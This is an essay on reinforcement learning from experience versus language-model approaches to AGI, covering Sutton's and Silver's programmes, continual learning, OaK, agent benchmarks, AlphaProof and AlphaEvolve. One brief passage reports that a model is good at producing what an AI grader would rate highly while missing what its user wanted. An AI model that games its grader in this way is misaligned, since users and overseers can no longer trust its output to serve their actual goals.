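Silver and Sutton's 2025 essay turned the theory into a research programme. Agents like AlphaZero, they write, discovered their own knowledge but never progressed from closed problems with one exact reward to the open-ended problems of the real world. Language models can handle a much wider range of tasks, but in adopting them the field gave up agents' ability to discover their own knowledge. Silver and Sutton want to recover that ability by changing how agents experience the world, act, receive rewards and think.

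Their agents would learn from long *streams* of experience. A health assistant connected to a user's watch, for example, could follow that person's sleep and exercise for months, learn which advice worked, and accept short-term setbacks to improve the person's health over a year. A chatbot, by contrast, typically answers a question and carries little or nothing over to the next conversation.

Their actions would be *grounded* in the environment instead of being limited to conversation. An agent might run programs, point a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory. Language models have already moved partway in this direction. Silver and Sutton cite coding models that learn from running their code and early agents that operate a computer through the same interface a person uses.

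The agent's reward would also be grounded in the consequences of its actions. In RLHF, a rater judges an answer before anyone has seen its consequences, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. An expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging the cake. A person who eats the cake and says it was good gives a grounded reward, even though that is a human opinion. Other grounded rewards include exam results, carbon dioxide levels and the measured strength of a new material.

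"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that rewarding an agent according to a person's judgement of its actions, rather than their consequences, usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. The agent cannot discover a strategy that its rater fails to appreciate. If AlphaGo's reward had been the commentators' opinion of each move, for example, training would have taught it not to play Move 37, which they first thought was a mistake. This is a strong argument against rewarding a system according to expert opinion, but developers increasingly train language models in other ways. The argument does not apply to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), for instance, where a program that passes its tests earns the reward however odd it looks.

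Users rarely want to maximise one measurement, and Silver and Sutton admit that a single reward signal doesn't seem to suit a general-purpose assistant. They suggest that a neural network could combine many signals into the reward. For a user who wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and step count, then adjust the mixture if the user is dissatisfied. They hope this feedback would also let people correct a badly chosen goal before it did much harm.

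Finally, the agents would plan and reason in terms drawn from their own experience as well as human ones. Human language is very unlikely to be the most efficient medium for thought, so an agent might learn a better one. It could also use a world model to predict, for example, how a user's heart rate would change after a recommendation to join a gym. Silver and Sutton add a historical argument. An AI trained to copy the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by appealing to spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world. This argument supports grounding agents in the world better than it supports non-human thought, because the physicists who went beyond Newton had new observations but still thought in human terms.

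Despite its slogan, the programme makes some use of human knowledge. Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that people are part of that experience. One of their leading examples, AlphaProof, started from human proofs. An agent that learned only from experience could still read a chemistry textbook as part of its environment and use whatever helped it earn reward, but its training would never reward it for reproducing the textbook.

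### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton's best-known argument for this approach is "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay from 2019. AI researchers have repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs, which helps at first. In the long run, Sutton argued, these programs lose to general methods that improve as computers get faster, above all search and learning. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that clever algorithms are still needed, but they have to be able to use more computation. AlphaZero succeeded without learning from human games, which left Sutton feeling "vindicated".

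Sutton thinks language models only partly follow the lesson. Training on the internet let developers use enormous amounts of computation, with far better results than hand-built language programs. But the internet is finite and the world contains vastly more than people have written down, so he expects a method that depends on human knowledge to eventually be limited by it.

Many developers hope to escape those limits with synthetic data, meaning training examples that a program generates. Sutton calls that "a big mistake", and Javed's explanation is that somebody has to decide which synthetic examples are good. If you wanted a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, you would first need experts who knew what data to generate, unless the drone learned from its own flights.

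Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same essay. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm*, a commentary from November 2026, treats every large language model as an example of the Bitter Lesson. It credits scale for the progress from GPT-2's readable sentences to GPT-6's work on Millennium Prize Problems, some of the most famous problems in mathematics. That progress is hard to reconcile with Sutton's more pessimistic statements. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, Sutton argued in June 2026 that generative AI is good at imitation but cannot evaluate its own output, so it cannot make real discoveries. This looks wrong in mathematics, where a proof checker can evaluate the output.

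Even so, the mathematical results fit part of Sutton's argument. Faster computers let a model make more attempts at checkable problems, which RLVR uses as training data, but they do not increase the supply of human text. Language models may have got past the limits of that text partly by learning from experience.

Sutton and Javed are not opposed to giving an agent prior knowledge. Sutton sees no reason in principle why it should conflict with learning, but says researchers have long favored prior knowledge and neglected learning. Javed says developers can do as much pretraining as they want, and that "the big disagreement" is about the model no longer learning once it goes on sale.

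### Simulation or the real world

Silver and Sutton wrote their essay together but have since taken different routes. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* describes the company as aiming for an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". The company plans to have its agents learn in simulations.

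AlphaZero could practise quickly and harmlessly in simulation, but an agent that learns from the physical world has to wait for things to happen. Silver and Sutton themselves observe that a new drug still needs trials that nobody can complete overnight.

Sutton and Javed, who founded Oak Lab in July 2026, think any simulation is too small. Their reason is the *big world hypothesis*, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. Two equally large minds cannot fully model each other, let alone everything else. Every agent therefore has to rely on approximations that suit its part of the world, and revise them when it moves or the world changes. A simulator is a small program that leaves out most of what the agent will meet, from the wear in a robot's motors to what people are thinking.

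Sequoia's interviewer objected that the newest self-driving car companies had trained their systems largely in simulation and then adapted them to real roads, with good results. Javed replied that a large team of engineers had to build those simulations, discover where they differed from real driving, and fix them. Javed also wants agents to practise in simulators, but ones they have learned themselves, so that they can correct a simulator's errors as soon as they encounter them in the real world.

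The big world hypothesis is a good argument that an agent must keep learning after it leaves the simulator. It leaves open whether the agent can first acquire general skills there, and self-driving cars are some evidence that it can. Ineffable's more serious problem is the gap between simulation and reality, which Silver and Sutton say AlphaZero's generation of agents never crossed. A richer simulation would narrow the gap. But if people have to design all the added detail, they are building in human knowledge again, and an agent can discover only what the simulation contains.

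Putting many agents in the same simulation is a partial answer, because each makes the world more complicated for the others. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reports that Wojciech Czarnecki, who will run Ineffable's science team, worked at DeepMind on agents that learned to cooperate in a three-dimensional game of capture the flag.

### Learning without forgetting

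An agent that lives in the real world has to learn continually, and today's neural networks are bad at that. If a developer updates a whole language model on one new example, the update also changes weights that older knowledge depends on. Researchers call the resulting loss of knowledge *catastrophic forgetting*. Cursor avoids it by collecting data from many users and updating its models on a large batch. This works for skills that the users share, but someone who wants to teach a personal copy of the model something unusual has only a single stream of examples.

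Sutton considers forgetting "totally curable". The first part of the cure is to let each weight learn at its own speed. In the simplest kind of network, the standard method changes a weight wᵢ like this:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α × error × xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the input attached to that weight, and the step size α is the same for every weight. In 1992 Sutton published an algorithm called IDBD, which gives each weight its own step size αᵢ and learns the step sizes along with the weights. A weight's step size grows if successive corrections to the weight point in the same direction and shrinks if they keep cancelling out.

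Some learning algorithms give each weight in a network its own step size, which controls how far a correction moves that weight. Suppose a program predicts tomorrow's temperature from today's temperature and a coin toss. At first it underestimates how much today's temperature matters, so the corrections to that input's weight are mostly in the same direction. The step size grows, and the program learns the weight quickly. The corrections to the coin's weight go up and down at random, so its step size shrinks until the weight hardly moves. Small step sizes can also protect old knowledge. If most of a network's weights have them, a new example changes only a few weights by much.

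The original algorithm worked for simple linear predictors. Oak Lab's first research post extends it to neural networks under the name NetworkIDBD. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* (2026), NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern in Sutton and Javed's tests, while the standard method also learned the noise.

The rest of the solution is to preserve a network's ability to learn new things. A network starts with random weights, which give training a variety of features to build on, but long training uses up that variety. Sutton and colleagues published a remedy in *Nature* called continual backprop, which keeps adding a few units with new random weights. Ordinary training then tests which of these units are useful.

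Javed says developers would have to train a new language model from scratch to use these methods, so that it learned its step sizes along with everything else. Oak Lab has not yet shown that this works at the scale of a commercial model.

Supporters of language models also reply that these models can already learn while they are in use. A model with fixed weights can read the rules of an invented game and play it, or see that its program has crashed and try something different. This is learning within the model's *context*, the text it is currently working from. An agent can also keep notes and read them at the start of its next task. In their essay, Silver and Sutton count adaptation in context as learning, so Sutton goes too far when he says that a finished language model "doesn't learn at all anymore".

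Javed's version is more careful. New context changes the situation in which the model makes its predictions, but the model has already learned how to respond to such situations, and its underlying concepts do not change. Javed compares this with people who lose their sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, because their way of walking depended on that sense. Over two or three years they relearn by watching their feet, and a page of notes probably could not replace that learning.

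How much this matters depends on the job. Notes are probably enough for remembering a client's preferences but may not be enough for a skill that takes months of practice, and nobody yet knows how many jobs require such skills. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm, fairly points out that AI systems already surpass people in many fields without continual learning, which is a reason not to treat it as the key to everything.

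During 2026 several new companies began working on continual learning. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, left to found Core Automation. The Decoder reports that he sees continual learning as one of the last missing pieces. *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (Kahn, 2026) describes Adaption Labs, which wants to build models that learn on the fly. However, the only product Javed named whose model weights keep changing after release is Cursor, which updates them in batches.

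### OaK

Sutton's plan for a complete agent is called OaK, short for options and knowledge. An *option* is a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping, such as "walk until you reach the door". AlphaZero and MuZero plan one move at a time, which works for Go, but nobody could plan a trip to another city one muscle movement at a time. People plan in larger steps, such as getting to the airport, and Sutton wants agents to discover such steps for themselves.

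*The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk that Sutton gave in 2025, describes how an agent would do this in five stages. A household robot might go through them as follows:

1. It constructs a *feature*, something it can detect about the world, such as whether a door is open.
2. It sets itself the *subtask* of making that feature true.
3. By trial and error, it learns an *option* that opens doors.
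4. It learns a *model* of the option, which predicts where the robot will be afterwards and how much reward it will have collected on the way.
5. It *plans* with these models, stringing together "open the door" and "go down the hall" without considering each turn of its wheels.

The stages run all the time, and the robot can build new features out of old ones, so its steps can get larger and more abstract. No programmer has to decide which abstractions it needs. Every part of the agent keeps learning, with a separate step size for each weight.

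Sutton told Sequoia that the field had no instances of an agent learning a model and then planning with it, but MuZero does this. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions the agent has discovered, which is more defensible. MuZero learned its own internal description of a game, but it still looked ahead one action at a time.

OaK is an incomplete design. Sutton says that some steps depend on reliable continual learning in deep networks, which is not yet available, and that another step has many candidate ideas but no specific proposal.

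### What the two companies have produced

Ineffable Intelligence has published no results, but in April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, which Kahn calls the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. The venture firms Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round, and Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker (en dit is zijn oplossing)* lists Nvidia, Google and the British state's AI fund among the other investors. *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google Cloud will supply the computing power, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

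In September the company added six senior staff, whom it calls cofounders. Four came from DeepMind, and three of those had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which reached the level of top human players at the video game StarCraft II. One of the three, Junhyuk Oh, will lead reinforcement learning. Oh's recent work used AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, so Ineffable may try to automate some of its own research. Silver has said that success would be comparable to Darwin's discovery of a law that explained all life. By early December 2026 the company had not announced any research findings.

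Oak Lab is much smaller. It has not said how much it has raised, although Sutton mentioned discussing investment with the Sequoia interviewers that day. Javed expects to hire slowly because recruits need to share an unusual view of the field. The lab's published research so far is the work on NetworkIDBD, which addresses an early step in the plan.

Its founders ultimately want a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans as events unfold while using only 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed concedes that this is impossible with current technology, since just holding a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton's estimate relies on hardware continuing to improve. If efficiency doubles every 18 months, it rises about a hundredfold in ten years, so a system that needed 2,000 watts today would need 20 by then, though Sutton and Javed have not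 built the 2,000-watt system.

Javed also expects the new algorithms to perform worse than language models before they perform better, and thinks the large laboratories will not pursue them for this reason, since they have products to sell. That may well be right. Poor results over the next few years would be little evidence for or against the approach, because Oak Lab's founders and its critics both expect them.

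## The case for starting from language models

The largest laboratories have products to sell, as Javed says, but their engineers also have technical reasons for starting from language models. Human text gives an agent usable knowledge of nearly every task. With that knowledge, the agent will sometimes solve a hard problem by luck, so reinforcement learning (RL) has a success to reinforce. People can also tell the agent what they want in ordinary words.

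### One system for many tasks

DeepMind trained AlphaZero from scratch for each board game, and MuZero for each Atari game. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton whether this separate training reflected a limit of RL itself. The philosopher Toby Ord had wondered whether a reward carries too little information for an agent to learn more than one thing at a time. Sutton answered that DeepMind had never tried to make one agent for all the games, and that an RL agent could treat chess and Atari as a person does, as different situations in a single life.

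That defends RL in principle. But when Patel asked whether RL had ever produced the transfer between situations that a general agent would need, Sutton said, "We're not seeing transfer anywhere." In RL, researchers try designs until one happens to generalise well, and Sutton thinks the same is true of the rest of deep learning.

Language models get their breadth from their training text, because one network has to predict plumbing manuals, court judgments and computer programs. For One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a wide range of tasks. One was to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console, for which Mollick knew of no public instructions. Fable studied the keyboard's two control apps to learn how its lights and knob worked, then wrote six playable games at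 the first attempt. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, by a definition that covers only intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer.

The range of tasks that language models can do now includes controlling robots. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's report that Fable can control physical robots even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. Its demonstrations included unscrewing a bottle cap and solving a puzzle cube. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for the previous version. Fable also beat most of the systems built specifically to control robots.

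Sutton distrusts evidence of this kind. Developers have trained these models on so much data that nobody knows what it included, so a success may involve less generalisation than it seems to. This is a serious problem with exam questions, because similar questions are often available online. It is less serious with Mollick's keyboard, and it matters more to a scientist studying generalisation than to someone who just wants the work done.

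### Getting the first reward

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, responded to the interview in an essay called "Animals vs Ghosts". Sutton's model for AI is an animal that learns from its own experience, but Karpathy replied that animals don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run within minutes, before it could have learned to by trial and error, because evolution has already set up most of its brain. Developers aren't going to rerun evolution, but they can pretrain a model on text from the internet. "Pretraining is our crappy evolution," Karpathy wrote. It solves what he calls the cold start problem, and RL comes afterwards.

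A simplified calculation shows how bad a cold start can be. Suppose a task calls for one particular program, 50 tokens long, and there are 50,000 possible tokens:

Random agent: (1/50,000)⁵⁰ ≈ 1 in 10²³⁵

Pretrained model, 0.90 per correct token: 0.90⁵⁰ ≈ 1 in 200

Better pretrained model, 0.95 per correct token: 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 1 in 13

The random agent will never earn a reward. With batches of eight attempts, as in the earlier GRPO example, the first pretrained model succeeds at least once in about 4% of batches, and the better one in about 47%. Real tasks accept many different programs, which improves the random agent's odds, but not nearly enough.

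This problem is easy to miss in board games. When two random players finish a game of Go, one of them has won, so AlphaGo Zero had wins to learn from in its first games. A language model that produces random tokens has no equally weak opponent to beat, so it has no such early wins to learn from.

*Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel's follow-up to the interview, points out that RL had already produced models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and write entire applications. Patel argues that nobody could have trained a model to do these things from scratch. He borrows a comparison from Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, who likened pretraining data to fossil fuel. The supply is finite, but economies needed it to get from water wheels to solar panels. Patel expects that someone will eventually build a general learner that needs no human data, and that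 it will probably outperform everything before it. He claims only that the first AGI may well need the data. In Go, AlphaGo learned from human games before AlphaGo Zero learned without them.

Sutton has two replies. The first is that learning from scratch may take a lot of resources, but a digital mind has to do it only once, after which its owners can copy it. He thinks the ability to copy matters much more than anything AI could learn from people. The second is that an agent learns from everything it senses, so it could build up a world model long before it earned much reward. Copying reduces the resources needed but doesn't solve the cold start, because the original agent still has to succeed. The second reply is more promising, but nobody has yet shown an agent that taught itself programming this way.

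Karpathy and Patel agree with Sutton that imitation isn't enough. In a review of 2025 that hsu.cy (2025) reposted, Karpathy attributes most of that year's progress to RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Companies kept their models about the same size and ran RL for much longer.

### Goals in ordinary words

The designer of a pure reinforcement learner has to turn a goal into a number, which can be awkward, as it was with the health assistant that had to balance fitness against sleep. The user of a language model can describe the goal in words. Mollick, for example, asked Fable to start a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment sales reps about park and water projects before they go out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce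 the first issues, wrote a marketing plan and proposed prices.

Mollick did not mention staying within the law or selling something customers would want in his request. People who write about business take these conditions for granted, so a model trained on their writing can infer them. If the reward were only dollars earned, the designer would have had to think of each condition and add it.

A model can still misread the request or pursue something else. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what its user wanted. It seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. Plain-language goals are therefore an advantage only if the model can and does follow them after later training.

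### Whether a language model has a goal at all

Sutton's main objection is more basic. He argues that a language model learns what a person did in each situation, with the implied advice to do the same. In his view, it can predict what someone would say but not what will happen. He also argues that pretraining doesn't define a right answer. When Patel suggested that the model's goal was to predict the next token, Sutton replied that this wasn't a goal, because predicting tokens doesn't change the world. He therefore rejects the idea that pretraining supplies prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, and such a guess is impossible without a right answer.

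This reasonably describes a base model, but RLVR can define a correct program as one that passes a set of tests, and the pretrained model's probabilities are then a first guess at which programs will pass. Patel gave the example of models trained to solve olympiad problems, and Sutton conceded that in mathematics "they can have a goal to find the proof". He considers mathematics a special case because it involves working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas an agent has to learn about the physical world by acting in it.

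The concession applies to programming as well as mathematics because, as Silver and Sutton acknowledge, an agent can run a program and see the consequences. The objection still holds for jobs in which nobody can quickly check the result.

Patel's further claim that imitation is just RL with one-token episodes goes too far. In pretraining, the network receives the correct token whatever it guessed, whereas a reinforcement learner finds out only how well its own choice turned out, and that choice affects what it sees next. Patel's better argument, which doesn't depend on this claim, is that imitation helps a model start learning from real results. He compares Sutton's complaint to telling someone who is pasteurising milk to stop boiling it because people will drink it cold.

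They also disagreed about how people learn. Sutton said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone to copy, and that no animal learns from examples of correct behaviour. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, make the bait and prepare the meat safely. Henrich argues that each generation has to copy its elders and then make small improvements. Sutton accepted this but called it "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". He thought that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

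*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a response on the forum LessWrong, traces much of their argument to the different examples they had in mind. Patel was thinking of science and engineering, and Sutton of infants. If AGI means doing most intellectual work, Patel's example is more relevant, because accountants and engineers depend heavily on what others worked out before them. Machines also don't have to acquire abilities in the order animals did. Sutton himself brought up Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find hard are often easy for computers and vice versa.

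Sutton's last argument is again the Bitter Lesson, that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice. He speculates that researchers get psychologically locked into that approach. The large laboratories don't seem very locked in so far, since they have been moving much of their computing power from pretraining to RL.

### Language-model agents at work

Supporters of this route can also point to work that language-model agents have already done. Bun is a tool for building and running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust, which catches many memory errors before a program runs. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner says the original had 535,496 lines and a rewrite would have taken a small team a year. In May 2026, about 64 copies of a pre-release Claude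 Fable 5 completed the rewrite in 11 days. They wrote over a million lines for roughly $165,000, according to The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*.

The job suited the agents unusually well because the old program defined what the new one should do, and a test suite with a million checks showed how much of the new program worked. People were still involved. Willison (2026) quotes Sumner as saying that he spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and getting Claude to fix the process that ran them.

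Sumner is not a neutral witness, since he discloses on Bun's blog (Bun, 2026) that he works for Anthropic, which bought the project in December 2025. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) found that Bun had made no full release by 27 July, more than two months after the new code went in. Over the previous 18 days, the number of open change requests from Bun's bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475. The 11 days therefore produced a version good enough to adopt, but much of the work of finishing it came later.

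A rewrite calls for little judgement about what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured that judgement in AI research by giving each model eight open-ended problems, such as choosing pretraining data. The model proposed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model used the result to choose the next one. Every model used the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill couldn't affect the comparison. Each run had 40 hours of computing on one H100 graphics chip.

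Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and the same budget. They compared each model with the best expert attempt on each problem, counting a model as twice as efficient if it reached the expert's score in half as many hours of computing. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, although the quality of their final results, regardless of computing used, had doubled only about every 15 months.

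These results are hard to reconcile with Sutton's remark that language models are "not about figuring out what to do". The models chose actions, received the results and chose again. However, Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance, whereas the best human experts first measured how much a score varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the research literature in 540 of the models' final submissions, and there was none in the human experts' submissions either.

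The models did much worse at ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six of them on tasks that staff at Epoch AI do themselves, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that the tasks in this series include graphic design and planning research projects, and that the models have to gather context and use tools as a member of staff would. In the October results, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65% on Epoch's marking scheme. When the Epoch researcher Anson Ho had earlier tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

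The models probably did better in TasteVal partly because they got a score after each experiment, whereas at Epoch they have to judge their own work. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert's, though four problems are too few to be sure of the effect. These systems are weak at evaluating their own output, though Sutton goes too far in saying they can't do it. People find such judgements hard too. Anthropic built a benchmark from experienced safety researchers' preferences between pairs of research proposals, and estimates that other researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time.

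Even so, the models are improving quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on a test that uses real freelance projects, from architecture to video editing, and counts only work as good as a paid professional's. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects to that standard when the test came out, and Fable 5 later completed 15.8%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

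No company has shown a pure reinforcement learner that could attempt this range of work. This is a strong practical argument for language models, but a weaker one about what pure reinforcement learning could achieve, because developers have put far more money and computing power into language models.

### Building the successor

Language models might also help to build whatever replaces them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz summarises an investigation of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. People still have to do part of the research, according to early evidence in Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026).

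Patel grants that today's models learn inefficiently, rely on a limited supply of human data and cannot keep learning on the job. He expects that if language models reach AGI first, the systems they then build will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision. On this view, a laboratory only needs to know how to build a model that can work out how to build Sutton's agent. But Sutton has no specific proposal for some of the steps in OaK, and filling them in may take the kind of new idea that neither the models nor the experts produced in TasteVal.

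## The case for combining the two

Patel expects language models to be a step towards Sutton's kind of agent, but Demis Hassabis expects the first AGI to combine the two approaches. In a retrospective ten years after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, Hassabis wrote that AGI will need the knowledge of the world in Gemini, Google's family of language models, and AlphaGo's methods of search and planning. He also expects it to need specialised tools. For instance, a model that needed a protein's structure could use AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

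### What Hassabis thinks is missing

Gemini learns from images, sound and video as well as text, and Hassabis thinks this is how it will come to understand the physical world. In a January 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, he argued that a model able to generate a realistic video has learned some intuitive physics, such as how liquids behave. Planning needs that kind of knowledge. A robot could simulate many ways of doing a task before it moved, as AlphaGo does with moves in a game. Hassabis said that current systems can't yet plan over years, as people do when they spend four years on a degree to get a better job.

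Hassabis is sure that large pretrained models will be a key component of AGI, but doubts they will be the only one. He disagrees with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who considers such models a dead end. If pushed, he would guess that AGI needs one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. He thinks DeepMind's best past work on continual learning was AlphaZero and its relatives, and he wants to combine their way of learning with models like Gemini. He concedes that games are much easier than the real world, and that nobody knows whether the techniques will work there.

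Hassabis sets an unusually high standard for AGI. A system has to match everything the human mind can do, including the work of the greatest scientists. One test he proposed, in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), is to train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. A language model might do most intellectual work as well as a capable human and still fail that test. Hassabis and the people who expect language models to be enough for AGI therefore disagree partly because they define AGI differently. He still expects AI to meet his standard soon. In January he put AGI five to ten years away, and by October he told Mint, in *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, that he expected it within two to three years.

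Others at DeepMind also expect progress from several directions. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, describes four pathways from AGI to systems that outperform large groups of experts: larger models and more data, new technological paradigms, better coordination between many agents, and AI that improves itself. A lab could pursue all four at once. The Russian summary *Что будет после AGI* (2026) gives AlphaZero as an example of self-improvement. But self-improvement can stall if the system has no reliable way to evaluate its results, according to Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”*. AlphaZero could use the rules of chess to determine who had won, and a system that writes mathematical proofs can use a proof checker to determine whether they are valid.

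### AlphaProof

Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean user states a theorem and then enters one step, or *tactic*, at a time. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. Otherwise, it shows what is left to prove, and the proof is correct once nothing is left.

*AlphaProof Paper*, domrigby's notes on an account by one of AlphaProof's developers, explains that proving a theorem in Lean is a lot like playing a one-player game. The position is whatever remains to be proved, and a move is a tactic. Go has a fixed list of moves, but a tactic can be almost any line of Lean, so a language model has to write the candidates. The same network estimates how many steps the rest of the proof will take. An AlphaZero-style tree search then uses both to decide which partial proofs to extend.

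The search needed one change to handle tactics that split a problem into several parts, because AlphaProof must prove every part to finish the proof. The search values such a tactic by its hardest part. To prove something about every whole number by induction, for example, AlphaProof has to show that the statement holds for 0, and that if it holds for any number it also holds for the next. If the network predicts that the first part will take two steps and the second nine, the search gives the tactic a value of nine, and a different tactic that leaves one problem of six steps would look better. Averaging the two parts would have given 5.5 and made induction look like the easier route.

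Thomas Hubert and colleagues described AlphaProof's training in *Nature* in 2025. The network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 proof steps written by people in Lean. That was far too little formal mathematics for a long run of reinforcement learning, so the team used a Gemini model to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, with several versions of each. This gave AlphaProof 80 million formal statements to practise on. It tried to prove or disprove each one, and trained on the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted. A bad translation did little harm, because a statement that differs from the original problem is still true or false, and Lean can still check a proof of it.

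These figures complicate the claim that AlphaProof generated 99.9% of its own data. It found nearly all the proofs itself, but the 80 million statements came from problems that people had written. AlphaZero did not need human-written problems because it generated new positions through self-play.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains during the test. A language model writes a great many variations on the problem, such as special cases and simpler or more general versions. AlphaProof practises on these with the same RL method, updating its weights as it learns. Proving an easy variation can teach it a technique it needs for a harder one, and eventually for the original. This is a form of the continual learning that Hassabis wants, though for one problem at a time.

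DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the best school students. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that the four solutions earned 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Students get two sessions of four and a half hours, while AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, and people had translated the problems into Lean beforehand. AlphaProof failed on both problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

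The result is strong evidence that AlphaZero's method can work outside board games when a language model proposes the moves. The system also needed Lean to check its proofs automatically, and few other subjects have a comparable checker.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, needs a less demanding kind of checker. The user provides a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that runs and scores any candidate. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the process as an imitation of natural selection. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. A language model modifies some of the better ones, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the best of these go into later prompts. The system uses two Gemini models, a fast one that produces many ideas and a stronger one that produces fewer but better ideas.

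AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing in a neural network. Multiplying two 4-by-4 grids of numbers by the method taught in school takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs 49. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports one that needs 48 and works for complex numbers. Gemini made a series of changes to a program that searches for such methods, and the improved program found this one.

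Saving one multiplication in 49 sounds trivial, but the saving grows with the size of the grid, because the same method can multiply blocks of numbers as well as single ones. A 1,024-by-1,024 grid allows five levels of blocks:

49⁵ = 282,475,249 multiplications

48⁵ = 254,803,968 multiplications

That is about 10% fewer.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports tests of the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in about 75% of cases and found a better one in 20%. Google also used it on its own systems. A scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve wrote recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide, and a faster piece of code cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

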